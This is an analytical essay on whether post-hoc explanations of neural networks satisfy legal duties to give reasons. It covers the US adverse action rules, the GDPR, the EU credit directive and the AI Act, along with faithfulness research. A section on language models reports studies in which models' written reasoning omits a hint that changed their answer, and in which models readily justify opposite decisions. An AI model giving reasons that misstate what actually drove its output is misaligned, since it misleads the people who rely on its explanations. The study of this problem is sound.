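# Whether post-hoc explanations of neural networks are faithful enough to satisfy legal duties

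## What the law requires and how post-hoc explanations are made

A lender that refuses a loan because of a neural network's output usually owes the applicant reasons, and the network does not supply them. A neural network is a function with thousands or millions of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit past cases. In lending, the inputs might be income, debts, length of employment and repayment history, and the output an estimated probability of default. The lender refuses applicants whose probability is above a cut-off. A reason such as "debts too high for this income" is not stored in any single weight, and no loan officer made that judgement.

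*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) distinguishes interpretable models, which a trained person can follow directly, from "black boxes", which need an external method to explain them. Logistic regression is interpretable because it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a lender can see how much an applicant's income affected the result. Górski notes that financial institutions often prefer such models because their staff find them easy to work with. A lender that uses a neural network instead has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output produced by a separate method after training.

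Laws in the United States and the European Union require lenders, employers and public agencies (here called decision-makers) to explain certain decisions. Whether a post-hoc explanation can satisfy such a duty depends on how the method produces it and how accurate the wording of the law requires it to be.

### How the methods produce an explanation

Many of these methods are feature attributions, which score each input feature for its influence on the output. For images, the features are pixels and the result is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels said to matter. The simplest version takes the network's score for one class, such as "pneumonia" on a chest X-ray, and computes the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel. One backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives, and pixels with large derivatives appear bright on the map. Grad-CAM, a widely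 used variant, uses a late layer of the network that produces many small grids, each recording where the network detected some pattern. It weights each grid by the average derivative of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together, discards negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. A derivative measures how a tiny change in a pixel would affect the score, which can differ considerably from the effect of removing the pixel.

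LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs no access to the network's interior. To explain one refusal, the method

1. makes many altered copies of the application, with some features changed at random;
2. runs the network on each copy and records the output;
3. gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the real application;
4. fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted results.

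In symbols, the explanation is the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the network, $\pi_x$ the weighting around the application $x$, $L$ the mismatch between $g$ and $f$ under that weighting, and $\Omega$ a penalty for complexity. If debt has the largest coefficient in $g$, the explanation names debt. The analyst chooses how to alter the copies and how fast the weights fall, and other choices can yield another answer. Many of the copies also describe people who could not exist, a fact that researchers have exploited to make discriminatory models look harmless.

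SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, takes its rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley had proposed in 1953 a way of sharing a joint gain among players who contribute unequally. In SHAP the features are the players and the prediction is the gain. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when only the features in the subset $S$ keep the applicant's values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

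$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features already in $S$. Weighting by the fraction averages that change over every order in which the features could join.

Suppose a model uses only income and debt, and predicts a 20 per cent default risk on average. For one applicant, it predicts 30 per cent given income alone, 40 per cent given debt alone, and 70 per cent given both. Income adds 10 points if it is included first and 30 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 20 points. Debt adds 20 or 40 points, so its value is 30. The two values sum to 50, the gap between this applicant's risk and the average risk. Shapley values always add up in this way, which makes them attractive to a lender that must rank its reasons.

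With 30 features, the formula covers more than a billion subsets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts specific to one type of model. A network also cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst has to fill the gap with values from other people's records or from a single reference case. The scores depend on this choice. For example, an applicant's income may count against her when she is compared with approved applicants, but in her favour when she is compared with everyone who applied.

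A counterfactual explanation contains no scores. It states a change to the input that would have changed the decision, and software finds it by searching for the nearest approved application:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = \text{approve},$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the real application $x$ and the altered one $x'$. Górski's example is an applicant who would have received the credit at 50 years of age or younger. That might expose age discrimination, but it is useless as advice. A variant called actionable recourse therefore restricts the search to things a person can do, such as cancelling credit cards. One refusal generally has many counterfactuals, and the definition of distance settles which of them the applicant receives.

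### What faithfulness means

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, the degree to which an explanation makes sense to the reader. If a network refused an applicant because of her postcode but the notice gives "high debt" as the reason, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A notice that gives the age of her car as the reason is faithful if the network relied on it, even if the reason seems odd.

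An explanation's faithfulness is separate from the model's accuracy. A network may predict defaults very well while its explanations are wrong, and a faithful explanation of a bad model will contain bad reasons. Such an explanation can still be valuable. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses an explanation to find the irrelevant feature behind a model's error. An unfaithful explanation would mislead the developer about where the problem is.

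Turning the definition into a measurement is harder, because researchers' methods disagree. Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures. In what follows, $s(x)$ denotes the model's score in favour of the decision it made.

- **Infidelity** tests whether the attribution scores predict what happens when the input changes. For random changes $I$, it is the average of $\left(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2$, the squared gap between the predicted and the actual shift in score. Lower is better.
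- **Sufficiency** applies to an explanation that names a set of features $R$. It is the fall in the score when the model receives only those features. A small fall counts as faithful.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in the score when the model receives everything except $R$. Here a large fall counts as faithful.

If a model refuses anyone with high debt or a missed payment, and an applicant has both, an explanation that names only the debt gets a perfect score on sufficiency, because debt alone leads to refusal. It scores zero on comprehensiveness, because the missed payment would have led to refusal even without the debt. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithful" leaves some choices open, and that these must be justified by the setting in which the explanation is used. Measuring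 faithfulness for a legal duty therefore requires considering that duty's wording and purpose.

### Adverse action notices in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant is entitled to a statement of specific reasons when a creditor refuses an application or worsens the terms of an existing account. Regulation B, which implements the act, gives the creditor 30 days from a completed application to send an adverse action notice. The creditor can include the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The statement must give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score.

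The official comments on the regulation contain the most exacting language on accuracy in any of the four duties:

- Comment 9(b)(2)-2 requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- Comment 9(b)(2)-3 relieves the creditor of describing how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" will do.
- Comment 9(b)(2)-4 confines the reasons, where the creditor used a scoring system, to factors that the system scored, and forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. The creditor must give the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.
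- Comment 9(b)(2)-5 leaves the method of selecting reasons open and describes two that are acceptable. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, taken either over all applicants or over those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar.

Under these comments, a creditor can give little detail and need not describe the model, but it must name the right factors. Shanklin and colleagues likewise read the regulation and the statute's purposes as requiring faithful reasons.

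The drafters of comment 5 had in mind a scorecard, which gives each factor its own points and bases the decision on the total. In such an additive model, the Shapley value of a factor is exactly the applicant's points for that factor minus the average points for it, because the other factors cancel out of every bracket in the formula. SHAP with all applicants as the comparison group then gives the same ranking as one of the two approved methods. This is presumably part of SHAP's appeal to lenders. Shanklin and colleagues examine a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons in a notice, which uses a version of the Shapley value. But in a neural network, factors interact and none has its own points, so there is no scorecard result for a new method to resemble.

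In 1976, a Senate committee expected the requirement to make creditors less inclined to discriminate, because they would have to explain their decisions. It also wanted refused applicants to learn where their credit standing was weak and to have a chance to correct decisions based on wrong information. These purposes all depend on creditors giving true reasons. If a notice lists a debt as the reason for refusal but the model relied on something else, paying off that debt won't help the applicant get credit.

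The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, expressly applied these rules to complex models in a 2022 circular. The bureau took the position that a creditor may not use an algorithm so opaque that the creditor cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and warned that creditors must be able to validate the approximations in post-hoc explanations. In a 2023 circular, it added that ticking the closest entry on its sample form is not enough if that entry is not the real reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Because circulars only interpret the law, the withdrawal did not change the statute, the regulation or the comments. The bureau's 2026 rule on Regulation B grew out of a November 2025 proposal on disparate impact (practices that are neutral on their face but burden one group more), the discouragement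 of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. The proposal did not address the content of notices.

### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers much more than credit. Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask a controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, whether it makes automated decisions about them. If those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, the controller must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the decisions' significance and expected consequences. The article does not mention accuracy, and for years lawyers disagreed over whether it covered the individual decision or only how the system works in general.

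The EU Court of Justice addressed the question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the dispute began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month, after an automated assessment found her credit standing too weak. The customer, called CK in the court papers, asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the credit scoring company that made the assessment, how it had reached the result. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the company had neither given her meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately explained why it could not. When CK tried to enforce that decision, another Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what the information had to contain.

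The Court answered that the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for people to understand which data about them went into the result and how the controller used it. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computational step is not intelligible enough to satisfy this duty. The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This describes a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not use the term. If the controller invokes a trade secret, it must submit the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

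The word "actually" is important for faithfulness because an account of a procedure that the controller did not apply cannot meet the standard, however clear it is. But the standard concerns the use of personal data and has no equivalent of the US rule against omitting a principal reason.

The Court closely tied the duty to explain to people's ability to contest decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR entitles a person facing a solely automated decision to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, and the Court reasoned that nobody can use those rights without understanding what happened. Access to the data also lets the person find and correct mistakes in it. A counterfactual may help people qualify next time, but the Court did not present that as a purpose of the duty.

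### The Consumer Credit Directive

Directive 2023/2225 creates a narrower right for consumers who apply for credit. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) entitles the consumer to a clear and comprehensible explanation from the creditor. According to Górski's summary, the explanation covers the logic and risks of the processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. The right applies even when the assessment is only partly automated, so a creditor cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the result.

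"Clear and comprehensible" describes how the explanation reads, and an untrue explanation can be both. The requirement of accuracy has to come from what the creditor must explain, which is the assessment it made and the effect the processing had on this decision. The surrounding text also indicates the explanation's purpose by making it part of a right to human intervention, alongside the rights to express a point of view and to request a review. A consumer who received invented reasons would be asking for a review of the wrong thing.

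Górski argues that an "explanation" should also include a justification, meaning the legal and social grounds on which the creditor may treat these facts as reasons to refuse, because a technical account alone produces formal compliance with no real effect. The article's wording gives him some support. It requires an explanation of the assessment "including" the logic of the processing, so the logic is only part of what must be explained. On his reading, faithfulness would be necessary but not sufficient. However, the article does not expressly require a justification, and a court could just as easily require only an explanation of what the creditor did.

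Member states had to apply their national versions of the directive from 20 November 2026, so the right is barely two weeks old. It binds creditors through those national laws, and where a state is late, the consumer may have to rely on the GDPR instead.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The right covers decisions based on output from the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include tools for hiring, education, public benefits and credit scoring, and it applies even when a human is involved in the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A job applicant could therefore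 qualify if a recruiter rejected them after reading a software ranking. The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure.

This wording also does not expressly require accuracy. The closest it comes is the phrase "main elements of the decision taken", which refers to the real decision, so an explanation that left out a decisive factor would be hard to reconcile with it. The purpose is again to let people challenge decisions. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, emphasises that aim. *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the explanation as a foundation for people to exercise their rights.

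Article 86 of the AI Act may matter little for consumer credit. Its third paragraph limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not otherwise provide it, and Górski concludes that Article 18(8) of the credit directive displaces Article 86 for credit scoring. In hiring, the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, so Article 86 applies more widely there.

Whether Article 86 already applies is unsettled. Article 113 of the act sets a default date of 2 August 2026, and an Austrian government handbook, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), gave that date for Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but only those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article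 86* shows, and the amending regulation did not change it. On the plain text of Article 113, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

By contrast, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the Article 86 right as following the high-risk timetable, which in practice delays it until December 2027. One argument for this view is that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, Section 1, which has been postponed. Until those rules apply, a deployer can argue that no system is high-risk in law. The counterargument is that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list already exists.

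An employer's argument from Article 111(2) is harder to answer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. For high-risk systems on the market or in service before Chapter III applies, the act covers operators, including deployers, only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date. Every hiring tool now in use predates December 2027, so an employer could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 today and will owe none later unless the tool's design changes significantly. A rejected applicant could respond that the recital on this grace period refers to providers and certification, and that the reasons given for the delay, missing standards and late national authorities, don't affect an employer's ability to explain itself. The wording of Article 111(2) still favours the employer. Providers and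 deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems don't change.

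## What tests and proofs show about honestly produced explanations

A lender can choose an explanation method in good faith and still send applicants the wrong reasons. Researchers have no list of the network's true reasons to compare an explanation with, so they test explanations indirectly. One way is to damage the network and see whether the explanation changes.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps change when random numbers replace a network's weights. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be describing what the network learned. They ran the test on networks that classify photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

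Their first test works backwards from the output:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue towards the input until no learned weights remain. The photograph network, Inception v3, took 17 stages.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others intact, with similar results.

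The second test changes the training data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network can only guess the labels of new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the analogy of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses are shuffled, it can't be used to learn how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

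They compared the maps using three measures. Spearman rank correlation measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, and they computed it both with and without the plus and minus signs of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch. The third measure correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes derivatives as the plain gradient method does, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps did not change no matter how much of the network was random. In the label test they changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as relevant. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM, also failed.

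Integrated Gradients averages the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. After several stages of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map. But the rank correlation between the map's signed values and the original's fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird stayed visible partly because the method multiplies by the image, whose outlines dominate the product even when the derivatives are random.

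Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembles a Guided Backpropagation map and often falls on the object that the network identified. They explained the resemblance using a network with a single layer of small filters, where the derivative for a pixel depends on which neighbouring units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area, so all the pixels there get the same score, but the pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge stand out on the map.

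A method that fails cannot show what the network learned from its data, so it is useless for finding the model's errors. It might still reflect the network's architecture, the arrangement of layers that is set before training. Passing the tests shows much less. Suppose a method worked out the true importance of every feature and then listed the features in reverse order. Every explanation would be wrong, but the method would pass both tests because its output would depend on the weights and the labels.

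### Criticism of the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had distorted the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well do so too, so the similarity between the two maps can't be used to judge the method.

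Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which they knew the correct map. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In another, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from a chosen group determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks, so it passed, and so did plain gradients. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that so many methods meet this condition that it can't separate good ones from bad.

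Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in the weight test. First, SSIM falls when two maps are uncorrelated, and they proved that pure noise gets close to the best possible score. Gradients in common networks behave much like noise, which may be part of why gradient maps did so well. Second, randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour in place. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, changing the upper layers cannot make it affect the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in a network with connections that carry signals past the layer unchanged, the new outputs still correlated strongly with the old ones. A faithful map should then stay partly the same, but the test gives it a worse score for doing so.

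Binder and colleagues also ran a test that alters the image instead of the model. They blurred the regions that each map scored highest and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, though it had ranked below both in the weight-randomisation test. They concluded that randomisation can show whether an explanation responds to the model at all, but cannot rank the methods that do respond.

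Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their main revision randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, instead of comparing two maps pixel by pixel. In this version, Guided Backpropagation ranks above plain gradients. All ten methods responded to the randomisation to some degree, but all scored poorly in absolute terms, and no method was best across the tasks. In some settings, a map of random scores did not rank last.

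The verdict on Guided Backpropagation and the use of the test to rank methods have therefore not held up. The requirement behind the test still holds, as does the warning that a convincing picture is no evidence of faithfulness. Both apply beyond images. For example, a lender could randomise its credit network and rerun its explanation software on past refusals. If the software kept giving the same reasons, it would be describing the applicants rather than the model.

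### Disagreement between methods

Methods that respond to the model can still give different reasons for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to models trained on four datasets. The amount of disagreement depended heavily on the data:

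- **Criminal risk scores.** The data covered 4,937 defendants, with seven features each. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negative rank correlations on several defendants, meaning that one method tended to put near the bottom what the other put near the top.
- **Credit.** Disagreement was generally stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features leave more room for different rankings.
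- **News articles.** Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position.
- **Photographs.** LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In 86 per cent of responses to a separate survey, people either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

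Disagreement doesn't prove that any particular explanation is false. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all fit a simple function to the model near one input. They differ only in what counts as near and in how they penalise errors. Two methods can therefore give different explanations that are each correct by their own definitions. This doesn't help an applicant much, because the notice lists a few principal reasons without mentioning the choices behind them. More computing power won't necessarily help either. Amoukou and Brunel find in *Regional Explanations* that LIME and Shapley values cannot reliably detect the features that matter locally, even when the calculation is exact and the features are statistically independent.

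### Reasons written by language models

A language model can explain its answers in prose instead of scores. Researchers test whether such explanations are faithful by planting a known influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. When the hint switched a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, and an exam hint is an artificial influence, but the experiment covers the favourable case, in which the model writes its reasons before the answer rather than afterwards.

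In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) studied explanations written after a decision in hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk assessment. Each prompt stated the outcome and asked the model to justify it. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in a detail such as a name suggesting the person's race or sex. Across 400 pairs and five models, the two explanations differed in length by 30 words on average, and also in tone, caution and reading level. The statistical tests show less than they seem to, because they check whether the size of a difference is greater than zero, and almost any variation in wording makes it so.

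Veldanda also asked each model to justify the opposite decision on the same facts, and measured how much the text changed. He treats this score as only a rough proxy, since it can't distinguish an explanation grounded in the decision from one that merely sounds different. The models justified the opposite decision in all but four cases, which were lost to technical errors, and this is more informative than the score. A lender that asks a language model to explain a refusal will get an explanation whether or not the stated reasons had any part in the refusal. The problem is worse if another model made the decision, because the language model then has no access to how that model reached it.

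Instructing two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to treat everyone's explanation equally, reduced the gaps between groups on the proxy by 78 to 95 per cent, but the differences in style remained.

### When an explanation rules anything out

These experiments test particular methods on particular models, but a proof can cover every model of a given kind, including cases where the lender is honest and the software calculates correctly. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask what a recipient can learn about a model from one explanation.

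Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that the recipient considers possible, $f$ the lender's actual model and $x_0$ the applicant. Once the applicant knows her score, the remaining candidates are

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}.$$

An explanation $E(f, x_0)$ narrows them down to the models that would also have produced the same explanation:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}.$$

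Ruling out a few odd models is not enough to make an explanation informative. The models that remain must be less flexible as a group than they were before. The first version of the paper measures flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best function in a set can match random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right].$$

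Here the $x_i$ are $n$ randomly drawn people, and each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, chosen by a coin toss. An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$. By this standard, an invented explanation that ignores the model is uninformative, and so is one that only repeats the score, even though the latter is perfectly faithful.

A small example shows how a true explanation can leave almost everything open. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated default risk is above 25 per cent, and an applicant's debts equal 40 per cent of her income. Consider two models of the risk, in per cent, for debt levels $x$ between 20 and 60 per cent of income:

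$$f(x) = 30 + (x - 40), \qquad g(x) = 30 + (x - 40) + \tfrac{1}{10}(x - 40)^2.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ give the applicant a risk of 30 per cent, and both have a slope of 1 at her debt level. A gradient explanation of either is therefore that one more point of debt adds about one point of risk. Cutting her debts to 30 per cent of income lowers her risk to 20 per cent under $f$, which gets her the loan, but leaves it at 30 per cent under $g$. The risk under $g$ never falls below 27.5 per cent, so no reduction in debt will get her approved.

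If any differentiable function is possible, the rival model can differ from $f$ at points arbitrarily close to the applicant. In their proof, Günther and colleagues take the function in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ that best matches the random labels and change it only in a tiny area around $x_0$, so that its gradient there agrees with the explanation. None of the $n$ sampled people is in that area, so the function matches their labels as well as before. The explanation therefore does not reduce the flexibility of the set.

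Limiting how fast the gradient can change restores information. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each point of debt, then

$$\left|f(x) - \left[f(x_0) + f'(x_0)(x - x_0)\right]\right| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}(x - x_0)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the applicant's risk after cutting her debts to 30 per cent of income must lie between 17.5 and 22.5 per cent, so she is certain to be approved. With $\beta = 0.2$, it could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent, and under $g$ it is 30 per cent. Limiting only the size of the gradient is not enough, because a function can still contain many tiny wiggles.

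SHAP needs a separate proof because it uses the model's behaviour far from the applicant. But apart from the model's overall average, her SHAP values depend only on points that share at least one exact feature value with her. A decision tree of unlimited depth can fit any sample of other people while separating those people from these points, so her SHAP values do not constrain how the tree treats them. This holds even for additive models built from such trees, where SHAP gives each feature's contribution exactly, so a correct explanation for one applicant can reveal nothing about how the model treats another.

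The main results are as follows.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | gradients are bounded and change slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual from a local search | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
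| Counterfactual proven to be the nearest | (informative even for these models) | no closer change would alter the decision |

The nearest counterfactual does well because it implies that everyone closer to the applicant than that point gets the same decision she does. Practical software searches for a nearby approval but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest.

Günther and colleagues also give a remedy that doesn't require changing the model. The lender can add a guarantee of local stability, which means that the explanation changes at a rate of at most $\delta$ within a distance $r$ of the applicant. For models with bounded gradients, a gradient explanation with this guarantee is informative.

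### Whether trained models are simple enough

One objection is that the proofs allow for absurd models that no bank would try to train, such as a function that fits random labels and changes sharply around a single applicant. If trained networks are smooth, explanations of them may be far more useful than they are in the worst case.

The evidence for smoothness is limited. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature. This shows that developers can build such models, but not that ordinary training produces them. Many standard networks consist of units that output zero for any negative input, which makes the whole network piecewise linear. The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the borders, so no finite $\beta$ applies, and Günther and colleagues prove similar negative results for functions of this kind. The noise-like gradients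 that Binder and colleagues describe are also evidence against smoothness. Krishna and colleagues' finding that methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression on the same data is weaker evidence against it.

Tree-based credit models look more promising because lenders often limit the depth of each tree. But such a model typically adds up many trees, and representing a sum of 500 trees of depth 3 as a single tree can require a depth of 1,500. The positive result for SHAP still applies in principle, since 1,500 is a finite limit, but it guarantees only that the explanation rules out something. Günther and colleagues do not settle how much information an explanation needs to be useful in practice, and they test no trained models.

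Another objection is that a local explanation is meant to account for one decision, not to reveal the model. This partly holds for a US adverse action notice, which has to name the factors behind a past refusal. It is weaker for an applicant who wants to know what would happen if her debts were lower, because that depends on how the model behaves on a different input. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods use the model's behaviour on inputs other than the applicant's, so it is fair to ask what their results reveal about the model on those inputs.

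The objection about simplicity also means that the lender has to provide the proof, because a smooth model helps the applicant only if she knows it is smooth, and she can't find that out from one explanation. The lender has the model and can measure its curvature, limit the depth of its trees or certify that an explanation is stable. Without such an assurance, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine current methods being suitable for regulation or high-risk uses, including under the AI Act. Few people who are refused a loan have the expert knowledge needed to interpret an explanation correctly. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a follow-up by Günther, Szabados and colleagues, says this knowledge is necessary because the results often don't mean what a reader would naturally take them to mean.

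## Experiments in which explanations hide discrimination

A lender that refuses women more often than men has a motive to give reasons that don't mention sex. Explanation methods can produce wrong reasons even when the lender is honest, so researchers have tested how a dishonest lender could use them. Some built models that discriminate by design, which meant they knew the true reasons and could check the explanations against them.

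### Hiding race and gender from LIME and SHAP

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) asked whether a company that wants to use a biased model for bail or credit decisions could hide the bias from customers and regulators. In their scenario, customers and regulators can submit cases to the model and run LIME or SHAP on its outputs, and they are unlikely to approve the model if they find the bias.

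For each of three datasets, Slack and colleagues wrote a rule that uses only a protected feature. The first dataset, known as COMPAS after a risk-scoring tool, covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the rule labelled defendants high-risk if they were African American. The second covers 1,994 US communities, and the rule predicted violent crime from the white share of the population. The third is the German credit dataset that Krishna and colleagues also used, and the rule classified loan applicants by gender. Any explanation that does not rank the protected feature first is therefore false.

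LIME and SHAP both query the model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. A model can therefore discriminate against real people but treat the artificial inputs differently, and the explanation will reflect only how it treats the artificial ones. Slack and colleagues built models that relied on one or two harmless features whenever an input seemed artificial. These were random features unrelated to race in the models for defendants and communities, and the size of loan payments relative to income in the model for loan applicants.

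Before the manipulation, the methods identified the real reason. For one defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and the random feature a coefficient of zero. After the manipulation, it gave race zero and the random feature 0.42. The table shows the share of test cases in which the protected feature was no longer the top reason.

| Data | Protected feature | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features |
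|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities | white share of population | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Loan applicants | gender | 91% | 85% | not tested |

When the models used two harmless features to fool LIME, it ranked those features first and second in nearly every case, and the protected feature came third about as often as any other. SHAP was harder to fool and still ranked race as the top reason for a third of the defendants. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP values add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread the scores over several features.

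The models built to fool LIME made the same decision as the openly biased rule in every real test case, but those built to fool SHAP did so for only 91 per cent of defendants, 80 per cent of loan applicants and 75 per cent of communities. The models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a company would benefit from knowing which method the regulator uses.

### Choosing an explanation that looks fair

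A lender that writes its own explanations can hide discrimination by choosing what to tell the applicant, without having to fool anyone's software. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that prefers one demographic group. Its model might have approved a refused applicant either if she had twice the income or if she belonged to the preferred group, and the bank could tell her only about the income.

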